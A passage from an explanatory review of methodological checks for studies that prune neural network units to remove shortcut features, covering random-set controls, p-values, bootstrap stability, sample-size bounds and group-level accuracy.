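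True backups, unlike counterweights, keep the shortcut working. To tell the two apart, one can measure how much the score differs after the cut between images with and without water. The difference is zero if the later unit was a counterweight and stays above zero if a backup remains. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backups in language models. It removes the primary components first and then ranks the others by how much the effect of removing each one has grown. A dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact network, so scores computed there would not reliably find it.

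Apart from a smaller test on GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, and they don't rule out true backups elsewhere. Image classifiers also have redundancy. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), removing all six attention blocks from an ImageNet classifier lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately.

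Pruning units in the penultimate layer of an ordinary classifier can't cause any of these interactions between layers, because those units feed only the class scores. Duplicate units in that layer can still preserve a shortcut, but pruning doesn't change their activations.

### Checks for a study of shortcut pruning

A study should compare pruning the chosen units with pruning random sets that contain the same number of units from each layer. Without this control, a gain attributed to the selection rule could be one that pruning any set of that size would have produced, for instance by shifting the boundary between classes. The experiment that pruned patch units on ISIC lacks this control.

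A few random sets aren't enough. If k of N random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the probability of such a result under random selection is estimated as

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

A test that compares the selected units with five random sets can't give a p-value below 1/6, or 17%, and reaching 5% takes at least 19 random sets. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used five, and some of its selected edits to language models did no better than the random ones. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used 320 in a language model. A few of these included neurons that the model depended on heavily, so the damage from random cuts varied widely. At the end of training, only 8 of the 16 selected sets did more damage than every random set. Random units can also be good detectors. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), the neurons selected to detect hallucinations beat the average of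 250 random sets from the same layers on trivia questions in every model, but those selected in a Qwen model did not beat the average on other data.

Removing the same number of random units may still be too weak a control, because removing a unit that is almost always inactive changes almost nothing. Kousar and Zia instead matched the size of the change. They measured how replacing a block's output with its average changed the network's activations, then applied the same change with its channels shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision network, the shuffled change did almost exactly as much damage on average as the real one, so the damage mostly reflected how sensitive the network was at that point. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real and shuffled changes had clearly different effects. Using only one shuffle could be misleading, since for one block of a third network the estimated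 difference was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten. A pruning study could similarly choose random units whose removal changes the layer's output as much as removing the chosen units does.

One list of units may not be the only location of the shortcut, so an audit can repeat the selection on bootstrap samples and on networks trained from other random starting weights. If the lists differ but pruning each one closes the accuracy gap equally well, the repair is repeatable even though the list isn't. If the gain also varies, the original result may have been luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the same idea to concept labels for units of a ResNet-50. Over 100 bootstrap samples, network dissection gave more stable labels than a CLIP-based method, perhaps because it uses where the concept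 appears in the image.

Rare features make any selection less reliable. One score for a unit is the probability that an image with the feature activates it more than an image without it. Yan and colleagues give a bound on the error of this score when estimated from n images, a share ρ of which show the feature. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 740 images if half of them show the feature, but about 18,600 if only 1% do. These counts come from a cautious bound, so fewer images will often be enough.

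Unit rankings can also reflect chance patterns in the network. To check for this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the whole method to networks with randomised weights. If the method finds units there that seem just as strongly linked to the spurious feature, its scores aren't evidence that training created such units.

Trying both zero and the average as the replacement value also prevents mistaking an effect of that value for an effect of losing the feature. In the two-unit bird classifier, zeroing the water unit gives every image the value for land. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, that is a dose of −1 for images with water and 1 (no change) for the rest. If worst-group accuracy rises with only one replacement value, a shift in the class boundary is a likely cause. Readjusting only the bias after each cut would test this.

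Overall accuracy can't show whether setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting it to its average. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no significant difference in performance between the two methods in a vision transformer. But in the two-unit example, the two methods misclassify opposite classes, and both still give 50% accuracy when the groups are equal in size.

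An audit also needs accuracy for every class and group, because a class can collapse while average accuracy stays steady. Group accuracy shows whether the gap between images with and without the feature has narrowed, or whether the classifier has simply begun to favour the class that contains the worst group. The number of images also matters. In Zhang's vision transformer, with 50 validation images per class, fine-tuning without pruning changed class accuracies with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The changes added by pruning 70% of the weights were only slightly larger, at 5.7 points. A drop of a few points in one class is therefore weak evidence of damage unless it recurs in other training runs.

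The researcher should fix the number of units to cut before looking at the test images. Otherwise the reported gain partly reflects choosing the number that happened to work best on those images, and a user without them couldn't reproduce it. In the experiment with class names written on images, choosing the number with the test images gave a noticeably larger gain than choosing it without them.

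The speckle study is a good model for this check. The researchers tried six set sizes on one group of scenes, kept the smallest set that recovered more than half as much as restoring the whole layer, and then measured the effect of that fixed set on new scenes. The random sets in a pruning study need the same treatment. Testing the chosen units at their best of 20 stopping points and the random ones at only one biases the comparison in favor of the chosen units.
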